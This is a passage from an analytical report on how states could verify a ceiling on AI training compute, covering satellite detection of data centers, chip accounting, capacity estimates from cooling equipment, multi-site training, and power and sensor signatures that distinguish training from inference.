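This is the work of a small public project whose coverage has grown quickly. The project began in November 2025 with a little over a dozen sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Its coverage was roughly 27 percent in July 2026, according to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026), and 44 percent by mid-September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Some of the increase could reflect better estimates, but much of it presumably came from people spending more time on the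 search.

Much of the missing capacity may be easy to find. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also notes that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of the world's AI computing. The 96 sites in its database in late November had a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, averaging about 157 megawatts each. Everlyn and Patel's company, SemiAnalysis, maps data centers for a different, commercial purpose and tracks over 1,000 of all kinds in China alone.

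Governments have better tools than either project. They can direct their own satellites, intercept communications and recruit informants, so a state could do better than 46 percent. How much better they do is not public. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* could only express hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate of China's computing capacity.

However, 46 percent is not the chance of finding a secret data center, because most of the companies in the database had no strong reason to hide, and many advertised their projects. The figure is also global, and most sites in the database are American. To check China's declaration, the United States would need to know the coverage in China, which could be much lower.

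### Where detection weakens

In *How to Catch a GPU*, a July analysis for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) concluded that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may fail to recognize smaller ones.

They argue that cooling equipment can reveal a large data center. A 10-megawatt AI data center can fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. A one-megawatt data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and a 0.1-megawatt one fits inside a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

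The table shows their findings and how long each site would need to complete a forbidden run on its own at 40 percent of peak speed. It includes a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP because Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed that figure for their agreement.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Can satellites pick it out? | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | Under 5 months | 3.5 hours |
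| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 4 years | 35 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Doubtful | 40 years | 15 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 400 years | 5 months |

With a ceiling of 10^27, the sites satellites would miss are too small to exceed the limit alone within a reasonable time. With a ceiling of 10^24, a site with 1,000 H100s could exceed it in about two weeks, and satellites would probably miss the site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect pressure to lower the ceiling over time, as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for dangerous capabilities. They argue that the search for hidden data centers would then fail before the other parts of an agreement did.

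Even with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, claim 5 is harder to check than claim 1. Eight linked sites with 5,000 H100s each could exceed the limit in a year, and each would draw only about five megawatts, which is below the range that satellites can reliably find.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is limited. It comes largely from one open test, in which Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in images identified every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller sites. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the test gives little evidence of where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies might find smaller sites.

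Recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. If a program examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand as a data center, analysts would have to sort through 1,000 false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists considers automated searches mostly conceptual for now.

Electricity records could narrow the search because data centers draw power steadily day and night. But smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines do too, and a foreign government would usually need the utility's cooperation to see the records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough that a government could plausibly examine each one. The same estimate puts the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000.

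The amount of computing that fits below the boundary also depends on the chips. Epoch AI puts the Stargate data center in Texas at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts. At that efficiency, 10 megawatts would support about 12,000 H100-equivalents. At Horinger, where Huawei's chips need more power for the same work, 10 megawatts would support fewer than 5,000. A site able to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year would need about 32 megawatts with Stargate's chips and 84 with Horinger's. Both are well above the boundary, but the site with Horinger's chips would be easier to spot.

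Deliberate concealment lowers all of these odds, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that it could leave even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents undiscovered.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

A state that cannot find every building can still try to account for all the chips. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so analysts can estimate the total number sold and subtract those with known owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

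Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If each chip were as fast as an H100, a million could equip 25 sites, each capable of a year-long run at the ceiling. There is no evidence that anyone has secretly built such a site, but the count is too imprecise to rule it out. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. A company could own 200,000 chips and declare only the buildings that held 150,000 of them.

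Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. Horinger and the VNET site at Ulanqab together account for at most about 30 percent of the 910Cs. If China declared only those two sites, the other side would know that several hundred thousand chips were missing from the declaration, even if it did not know where they were.

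A smaller omission would be much harder to notice. A 5 percent error in the estimate of Huawei's sales would amount to about 75,000 chips. If these were all 910Cs, they would equal 57,000 H100s, more than enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year. The parties could use chip counts to detect a hidden site of that size only if they knew production more precisely, for example by recording each new chip as it left the factory, much as New START required Russia to announce missiles leaving Votkinsk. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if such tracking worked, the parties would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

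## How closely can the size of a run be estimated from outside?

Once a state has found a data center, it can estimate the site's computing capacity from images of the cooling equipment. It can use that estimate to check claim 2, that the declared capacity of each site is right. Claim 3, that a declared run stayed under the ceiling, is harder to check because the size of a run also depends on how many of the chips the operator used, how efficiently they ran and for how long.

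### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment limits how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI uses three steps to estimate the number of chips from this limit.

The first step is to identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and estimate how much heat each can remove. The researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products. They found that a unit's capacity closely follows features an analyst can see from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. This gives them the IT power, the electricity that the computers can draw:

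IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The researchers divide by the cooling overhead because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Permits and company announcements often give the power of the whole facility, which is higher than the IT power. To compare the two, the researchers multiply IT power by a ratio called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). They assume 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless they have better evidence.

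The second step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers, and the researchers set it at 1.14. For servers not made by Nvidia, they use a combined overhead of 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts accounts for 1,740 watts of IT power.

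No one can see from above which chips are in a building. If the company has not disclosed this, the researchers look at which chips the owner was buying at the time and assume the chips went into service about three months after the sale. For example, they assume a Microsoft data center running by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200 chips.

The third step converts the chips into a common unit:

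H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak speed of one chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The peak speed is the chip's maximum for 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use.

### How accurate are the estimates?

The researchers could check the first step against a true cooling capacity in two cases, and their estimates were almost exactly right in both. One was a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

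That test covered cooling capacity, not IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 megawatts of IT power for each building at the site, well under half of what those towers could cool. Even a perfect estimate of cooling capacity can evidently be far from what the computers need.

In other cases, where the researchers had a reference value for IT power, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. This range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI had used the same reference data to adjust the model after its first estimates had larger errors. Based on the product specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice the estimate.

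Epoch AI judges that, overall, 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates a site at 100 megawatts, the real figure should be between 71 and 140 megawatts four times out of five. For about 19 of the 96 sites in its database, the estimate would be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

Combining several sources can narrow the range. For one building at the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six estimates of total facility power, some from direct reports of power capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers judged 147 the most trustworthy.

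For claim 2, an estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 is good enough to catch gross cheating. If a state truthfully declares 100,000 H100-equivalents at a site, an outside estimate should usually fall between 71,000 and 140,000. If the site actually holds 200,000, the estimate should usually fall between 143,000 and 280,000, so the two ranges don't overlap. But a site that holds 130,000 would often produce the same estimate as an honest one.

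### What the cooling equipment can hide

The worst published error came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook the fans of air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove much more heat because they evaporate water. Their model therefore produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers noticed the mistake because that was far too much for a building of that size, but a similar mistake at a smaller site might have produced a plausible estimate.

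The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. For these, analysts have to rely on permits, company statements or chip counts. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space. Analysts could count backup generators instead, since operators often install enough to power the whole site, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have fewer.

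The chips themselves may be a bigger source of error than the cooling. The five buildings that Epoch AI lists at Omaha, two of them not yet built, all have the same estimated IT power but very different amounts of computing:

| Building | In operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
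| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The fifth building would do ten times as much computing as the first on the same power, because Google would fill it with newer chips. Google could also put new chips in the old buildings. If it refitted the first one with the mix of chips in the third, Omaha would gain 71,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough for a year-long run at the ceiling, and its cooling towers might look the same.

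A chip estimate goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single data center has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. At these rates, a megawatt at the largest sites supports about 40 percent more computing each year. Misjudging the age of the chips by one year would produce an error as large as the factor-of-1.4 margin on the power estimate, and the two errors could compound. At Huawei's Horinger campus, where both power and chip age were uncertain, the top of the 90 percent interval was almost four times the bottom.

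### One gigawatt at Colossus 2?

Colossus 2, the data center Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, was an unusually public test of the method. On 17 January 2026, Musk announced that it was operational and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI disagreed two days later. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Epoch AI's satellite images showed about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run the announced 550,000 chips at full power even in winter.

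Company figures later supported the satellite evidence. SpaceX, which now owns the site, described a first cluster of about 110,000 processors and 210 megawatts in its S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public. A second cluster added 110,000 processors and 220 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches the first cluster to October 2025 and the second to April 2026. On that timeline, the site had only about 200 megawatts of computing equipment running when Musk made the announcement. It reached an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power in mid-June.

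The best evidence for the method comes from the months before the announcement. *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, from SemiAnalysis, counted 119 chillers at the site by 22 August 2025 and estimated that they could cool roughly 200 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from 8 September and also estimated 200 megawatts. The filing's figure of 210 megawatts is within 5 percent of both estimates.

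Predicting capacity was harder than measuring it. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2's total facility power would reach one gigawatt in February 2026. By January it had moved its forecast to May.

Musk had claimed more than he had, whereas a state under a limit would want to declare less than it had. Satellites are better at exposing overstatement, because a site without enough cooling cannot run its chips at full power. If a site has more cooling than its declared chips need, the owner can say that the extra units are spares or that the next building will use them. Google's towers at Omaha show that an honest owner can have a large surplus.

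The filing also raises a problem of definition. Nvidia's GB200 is strictly a "superchip" that contains two B200 chips, but people in the industry often use the name for a single B200. Epoch AI usually assumes that such figures count single B200s. If a state declared "110,000 GB200s" and the other side misread the term, its estimate would be off by a factor of two, which is more than the usual error in a satellite estimate. The parties would have to define a chip as carefully as New START defined a deployed missile.

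### How soon could Omaha reach the ceiling?

Google's Omaha data center is no longer among the largest. Epoch AI estimates that it holds 199,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth as many as Colossus 2. But in August 2024 the world's largest site had only about 80,000, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*.

The time Omaha would need for a run at the ceiling depends on its utilization, the share of peak speed that its chips achieve. A reasonable figure is 35 percent, between the common assumption of 40 percent and the 30 percent that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses for a very large run. The time is then:

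10^27 ÷ (199,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 7.3 million seconds, or 84 days

If the capacity estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the true answer could be anywhere from 60 to 118 days. The utilization is also uncertain, and nobody can see it from outside. The next table lets it vary from 25 to 50 percent:

| Utilization | If Omaha holds 279,000 | If it holds 199,000 | If it holds 142,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
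| 50% | 42 days | 59 days | 82 days |
| 35% | 60 days | 84 days | 118 days |
| 25% | 84 days | 118 days | 165 days |

The longest time is now almost four times the shortest, and changing some assumptions could widen the range further. A run with 16-bit numbers would take about twice as long. The third building has more than half of Omaha's computing power, and Epoch AI inferred its opening date, 30 June 2026, from how little construction work remained in mid-May. If that building were not yet running, a run at the ceiling would take 190 days at 35 percent utilization.

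All these figures also assume that Google would use every chip at Omaha for one model. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* cautions that its numbers show the power a site can draw, not the power it is drawing, and that operators can divide a site among many jobs or customers. It is only a guess that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, is the user at Omaha.

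An outside estimate gives an upper limit on how much computation a site could have done. Even at 100 percent utilization, which no real run achieves, Omaha's 199,000 H100-equivalents would need 29 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. If all the buildings had opened two weeks ago, the other side could be fairly confident that Omaha had not yet broken the ceiling by itself. After a few months, the limit is too loose to show this. In a year at 35 percent utilization, Omaha could perform 4.3 × 10^27 operations. If Google declared a run of 9 × 10^26, a satellite estimate would be equally consistent with that number and with a run twice the size.

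The gap can be even wider at the biggest sites. OpenAI says it pre-trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at Abilene. If these were B200s, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, 100,000 would make up about a quarter of the site's present capacity. They would need a little over two months to reach 10^27, while the whole site could do it in 16 days. An analyst who knew only Abilene's capacity could not have worked out the size of the run.

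Capacity estimates are most useful for small sites. A site estimated at 10,000 H100-equivalents could not reach the ceiling alone within a few months, even with any plausible error in the estimates of its power, chips or utilization. But it may be one of several sites contributing to a larger run.

### One run on several sites

Developers have practical reasons to spread a run over several data centers. *ScaleAcross* (2026), a paper on the networks this requires, says large models are pushing single data centers towards their power and cooling limits. It is often easier to find a few hundred megawatts in each of several places than several gigawatts in one.

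The usual method is data parallelism. Training proceeds in steps, and in each step the model processes a large batch of text. The computers then calculate the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to shift each parameter to improve the model's predictions. With two sites of equal speed, one step goes as follows:

1. Each site begins with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each processes half of the batch and calculates its own gradient.
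3. The sites send each other their gradients and combine them.
4. Both apply the combined gradient, so that their copies are identical again.

Developers can also divide the model itself, for example by putting its early layers at one site and its later layers at another. *PowerScale* (2026), a study of training across sites with limited power, finds this inefficient and brittle over ordinary long-distance networks. Data parallelism is easier because sites can work independently until the end of each training step.

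Training one model across several data centers is difficult because they must exchange gradients. A gradient has one number for every parameter, so for a large model the data centers must send trillions of numbers at each step, and the chips may sit idle during the transfer. Epoch AI calculated whether this would rule out very large runs. In its scenario, 23 data centers in the eastern half of the United States, linked by 4,800 kilometers of fiber, would use 10 gigawatts to train a model of 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days. The run would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 50 times the ceiling in the reference case.

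A step would last about five seconds, and the researchers wanted the exchange to take no more than a quarter of a second. Distance was a minor problem, because a signal needs only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. The larger problem was capacity, since neighboring sites would need links of six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and the run would take at most five days longer than on a single site.

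A run at the ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would need much less bandwidth. For example, a model with one trillion parameters could be trained on 160 trillion tokens in a year at eight sites with 5,000 H100s each. If batches were scaled down by Epoch AI's rule to about 310 million tokens, the sites would exchange gradients about once a minute. Spending three seconds on each exchange would use only 5 percent of their time. This would require about five terabits per second between neighboring sites, a tenth of what Epoch AI assumes one pair of optical fibers can carry.

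### How far had developers taken it by 2026?

The leading developers were already training on more than one site. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, according to Epoch AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of such runs, gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of one developer coordinating many sites. Nvidia tested the method over a longer distance, training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, and has since begun to sell the technique as a product. Lockwood notes in *Multicluster training* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, introduced networking equipment for what he called "scale-across" computing in 2025. Microsoft planned a network of large AI data centers in different regions that could train models together.

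Most of these projects depend on fast private links, but a newer approach needs far less communication. Google DeepMind trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over links of two to five gigabits per second (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). That is roughly a thousandth of the bandwidth the eight-site example would need, though the model was much smaller. Each group of chips computes for longer between exchanges and does not wait for the others. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization over the same links.

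In related experiments, models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 percent for conventional training. The system kept running when the researchers disabled whole islands. It could also combine different generations of chips in one run, including two of the four kinds that Google has at Omaha. A developer could therefore add both older and smaller data centers to a run.

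A model with twelve billion parameters is small by 2026 standards, and Google DeepMind has not shown that the method works equally well for a frontier model. The speed of the links is the important detail for verification, because Douillard says existing internet connections between data centers can more or less provide it. A developer would therefore not have to lay new cables that someone might notice.

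Volunteers and small companies have also trained models together over the internet. These runs have been growing about twentyfold a year, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that such groups are unlikely to match the frontier developers' computing this decade. A government or large company that already owns many data centers would not have the same difficulty gathering enough computing.

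### Adding the sites together

If three data centers each contribute 4 × 10^26 operations to the same model, the run totals 1.2 × 10^27 and breaks the ceiling, although no single site comes near it. A per-site limit would permit this. The parties therefore have to apply the ceiling to the model and add up the computation from every site used to train it. They would also need to declare linked sites by their combined capacity, or eight linked sites of 5,000 H100s each could go undeclared.

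Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that this kind of accounting is feasible. A few companies own most of the chips, so a government can track their purchases even if they spread the chips over many buildings. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing, and they could share this information to prevent anyone from splitting a run among several providers. Each site in a distributed run would also be too big to hide.

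This argument works well when a government supervises companies on its own territory. But between two states, the government whose honesty is in question holds the purchase and rental records. The last point also fails for sites of 5,000 H100s, which satellites may miss.

Summing estimates across sites reduces some errors. If the capacity estimates for eight equal sites are each off by a factor of up to 1.4, and the errors are independent, the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the total should usually be within about 13 percent of the true figure. But if an analyst has mistaken the type of chip that a company uses everywhere, every estimate will be wrong in the same direction, and the total will be no more accurate than the individual estimates.

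The larger uncertainty is which sites to add together. A satellite cannot show whether two data centers that share a fiber route are training one model, training two, or passing customers' requests back and forth. If the other side added up every site in a country with many large data centers, the total would exceed the ceiling many times over, even if each run was legal.

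## Can remote sensing show what the chips are being used for?

To add the right sites together, a state would have to know what the chips at each one were doing, so it would have to check claim 4, that the chips did what the other side declared. A false declaration could hide a run over the ceiling. If a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents spent half a year on a training run that its owner had declared as inference, the run would reach about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP.

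The "purpose" of a chip can mean three things. One is the activity, which may be training, inference or other computing, such as weather forecasting. These activities use electricity and networks differently, so an outsider with the right sensor has some chance of recognizing them.

Remote sensing also cannot show which model the chips are working on. This matters because the ceiling applies to each model's total computation, wherever it took place. To identify the model, a state would need its code, parameters or training records, or a person who had seen them.

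Purpose can also mean intended use, such as selling a chatbot or planning military operations. The evidence of intended use is in contracts, budgets, orders and conversations. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP applies whatever the model is for, but a government that suspects a rival of building a weapon will want to know what the model is for.

### Telling AI sites from other data centers

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that satellites were unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers and might even struggle to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. By an estimate they cite, more than 80 percent of the electricity data centers used at the time went to work other than AI, so most of the data centers an analyst found would have been irrelevant.

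The features that Epoch AI now looks for usually distinguish a large, modern data center from a warehouse or factory. But a data center that stores photographs or runs company software can have the same cooling equipment, generators and substation as an AI data center. Epoch AI is less likely to confuse the two because it relies on public leads.

The amount of cooling relative to a building's size is a better clue. At Horinger, Epoch AI's researchers used it to separate buildings that probably held powerful AI chips from nearly identical ones that probably did not. Scher and Thiergart had considered this clue but expected that a determined state could hide the difference fairly easily. Their judgment now looks too pessimistic for large, undisguised sites, but it still holds for buildings without visible cooling, like Amazon's, and perhaps for any site whose owner wants it to look ordinary.

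Even a confident identification would show only that a site contains AI chips. Operators can use the same chips for training and for inference, and both produce heat.

### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate gradients at the same time, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange them, which takes less. No chip can begin the next step until the slowest has finished, so their power use rises and falls together. They may also pause together while the system saves a copy of the model, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

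*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle using published measurements. In the model, a step takes about a second, calculation fills 55 to 80 percent of that time, and power drops by around 30 percent during the exchange. The power draw of a 100-megawatt run would therefore swing by about 30 megawatts with each step. Meta reported sudden power changes of tens of megawatts while training its Llama 3.1 model. Because the chips stay synchronized, the same change appears at the substation and where the site joins the grid, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on designing data centers and grids together.

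Inference depends on when users send requests. The chips process each prompt in a short burst of heavy calculation and then generate the answer piece by piece, which uses less power. Modern systems add new requests and remove finished ones at every step. Because thousands of people ask questions of different lengths at different times, the bursts overlap and don't form a steady rhythm. *Forced Oscillations* adds that an operator may divide inference among smaller groups of synchronized servers, which makes the fluctuations smaller.

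Utilities already notice oscillations from data centers, but may not learn what caused them. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the problems data centers cause for power systems, lists an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles per second in the data center load of Dominion, an American utility, in 2022–2023. Power use can fluctuate that fast within each step of a training run, but the review does not attribute this oscillation to training.

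### A meter at the grid connection

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a single power meter for a whole site could reveal a large training run. They simulated five-minute recordings from two versions of the same data center. A large training run used 90 percent of the peak power in one version, and inference used the same share in the other. Both versions also ran smaller training jobs in the background.

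Their program divides each recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. It then looks for a strong frequency that persists from one piece to the next. It allows that frequency to shift slowly, because overheating chips and congested networks change the length of a real training step. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency found 98 percent of runs whose average rhythm stayed constant, but only 59 percent when a rhythm of about one cycle per second typically drifted by 0.1 cycles per second, and 23 percent when it drifted by 0.4. The new program found at least 96 percent of runs at every level of drift the researchers tried, and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the recordings with no training run.

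An honest site produces 288 five-minute recordings a day, so a 1 percent error rate would mean about three false alarms daily. The researchers also combined each day's recordings, which reduced false alarms to roughly one honest site in a thousand.

To show what the chips are being used for, an electricity meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so an ordinary electricity bill would be useless. When the researchers averaged over a full second, detection fell to about a third.

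They also simulated operators who tried to disguise the rhythm. Most of the disguises failed. The most effective one hid 13 percent of runs for a whole day, but in a small real experiment it required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. If that increase held for large models, a state using this disguise to build the equivalent of a 10^27 FLOP model would need nearly 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

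These results are promising, but they come from simulated power data. The model of inference is the weaker part, because the researchers built it themselves and have not compared it with measurements from a real site. If real inference has more rhythm than they assumed, the program will produce more false alarms. Large training runs may also have slower steps. The eight linked sites described earlier would exchange gradients only about once a minute, far below the frequencies that the program searched. A verifier could search for slower rhythms, but would need to analyze longer pieces of the power data.

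Ordinary engineering could also weaken the signal. Large power swings are bad for the grid, so operators have reason to smooth them with software, changes to the chips' power use, or batteries in the racks. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes these methods and notes that grid-connection rules may limit oscillations. A battery that charged during each exchange and discharged during each calculation could make the load look flat from outside. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter between the battery and the chips. If the batteries are in the racks, that meter has to go inside the building.

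Even the first meter would need the host country's agreement, because the researchers assume the verifier owns it and the operator cannot tamper with it. Oscillations from training can spread into the wider grid, so a foreign government might in principle detect them from a distance. That would be harder than what the researchers simulated, because many data centers and factories share a grid.

### Sensors closer to the chips

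Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a sensor near the chip by clamping a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their program distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to it.

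A single chip does not exchange gradients with other chips, so it lacks the large swings in power that this exchange creates. The program relied mainly on the brief drop in power when the chip updates the model's parameters, a step that is limited by memory speed and does not occur in inference.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses sensors built into Nvidia's chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar readings once a second, to detect training. Its program was 98.2 percent accurate across nine types of GPU, but it caught only 43 to 87 percent of the most difficult disguised workloads when the kind of disguise was new to it. A more basic problem is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this.

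Both programs learned from examples of training and inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a different approach that Scher and Thiergart had proposed. The verifier records the chip doing the work its operator has declared, then looks for anything that differs from the recording. In 23.4 hours of measurements on one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training. It also caught all 188 hidden episodes in a continuous test, usually within a few seconds.

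The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held, a verifier monitoring 100 chips would get about 11 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but the calculation shows how accurate a monitor must be to be usable on a large site. The test model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters. The verifier must make the first recording on the operator's own hardware, and if the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and never raise an alarm.

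The table compares the sensors. None of these experiments used a meter for a whole rack. Such a meter would record the combined power of many chips and belong somewhere between the second and third rows.

| Sensor | Where it is | What it records | What it could show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite camera | Outside | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat at one moment | That the site is probably running | Real sites, but no test of training against inference |
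| Fast meter on the grid connection | Edge of the site, with the host's consent | Total power, at least twice a second | One large synchronized job | Simulation |
| Current probe on a chip's cable | Inside | Rapid changes in one chip's current | Training, inference or other work on that chip | One H200 in each study |
| The chip's own sensors | Inside, under the operator's control | Power, temperature, memory use and similar readings | Whether that chip is training | Nine types of GPU |

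A satellite could not replace the meter even with a much better thermal camera. Heat takes time to pass through the cooling system, which would smooth out changes that last less than a second.

### Network traffic

Network traffic is another clue to what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart point out that separate groups of chips need to communicate very little for text inference, because they handle different requests. In training, they have to share gradients. Someone who could measure the traffic between the eight linked sites might notice a burst every minute, even if they couldn't read the data. With Google DeepMind's low-bandwidth method, the training traffic would be much easier to miss among other traffic.

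Even encrypted traffic between users and a model can be informative. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, reviews several experiments. In one, researchers worked out the topic of 53 percent of a chatbot's responses from the lengths of the encrypted pieces. In another, researchers identified which model had produced the traffic with 97.7 percent accuracy, averaged so that common and rare models counted equally.

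An intelligence agency would first have to intercept a site's traffic. It might then use such methods to confirm that the site serves customers, and perhaps with which model. It would learn nothing about chips in the same building that were training another model and sending no data outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that record a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving the site, but a verifier would need the operator's cooperation to install them, so this would not be remote sensing.

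### When training includes inference

The boundary between training and inference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model attempts many problems, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. Software scores the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters to make successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing. Developers can alternate between generating attempts and updating the model on the same chips, or use separate chips for each.

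Sensors could mistake reinforcement learning for inference. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of training, none of which was reinforcement learning, and every training recording included at least one complete parameter update. If the chips in a reinforcement learning run spent nine minutes generating attempts and one minute updating the model, a five-second recording at a random moment would usually contain only inference. If separate chips generated the attempts, a sensor on one of them might never record an update.

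Inference can look like training too. Kimpson and colleagues note that chips may work in a regular cycle when an operator processes a large batch of questions with no users waiting, for example to evaluate a model. The same can happen on servers that only process prompts. Their meter would detect the cycle but would not show whether any model had changed.

Some computing cannot be classified when it happens. A company might run inference to answer customers' questions in March, then use the answers to train a new model in June. No sensor could have recorded that later decision in March, so the parties would have to agree on whether to count the March computation towards the new model. In the reference case, post-training counts towards the ceiling, but the parties would still have to specify whether this includes the attempts generated during reinforcement learning. If those attempts were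 excluded, a large part of the run could go uncounted.

Detecting training would not prove a violation, because the reference case allows any number of runs below 10^27 FLOP. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their program would also detect permitted training and cannot determine how large a run is or which model a rhythm belongs to. The program would be most useful at a site where the owner had declared that no training took place.

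### Customers, models and military use

Images reveal even less about the model and its intended use. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips from larger companies, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. A new tenant could start using the chips without any visible change to the roof.

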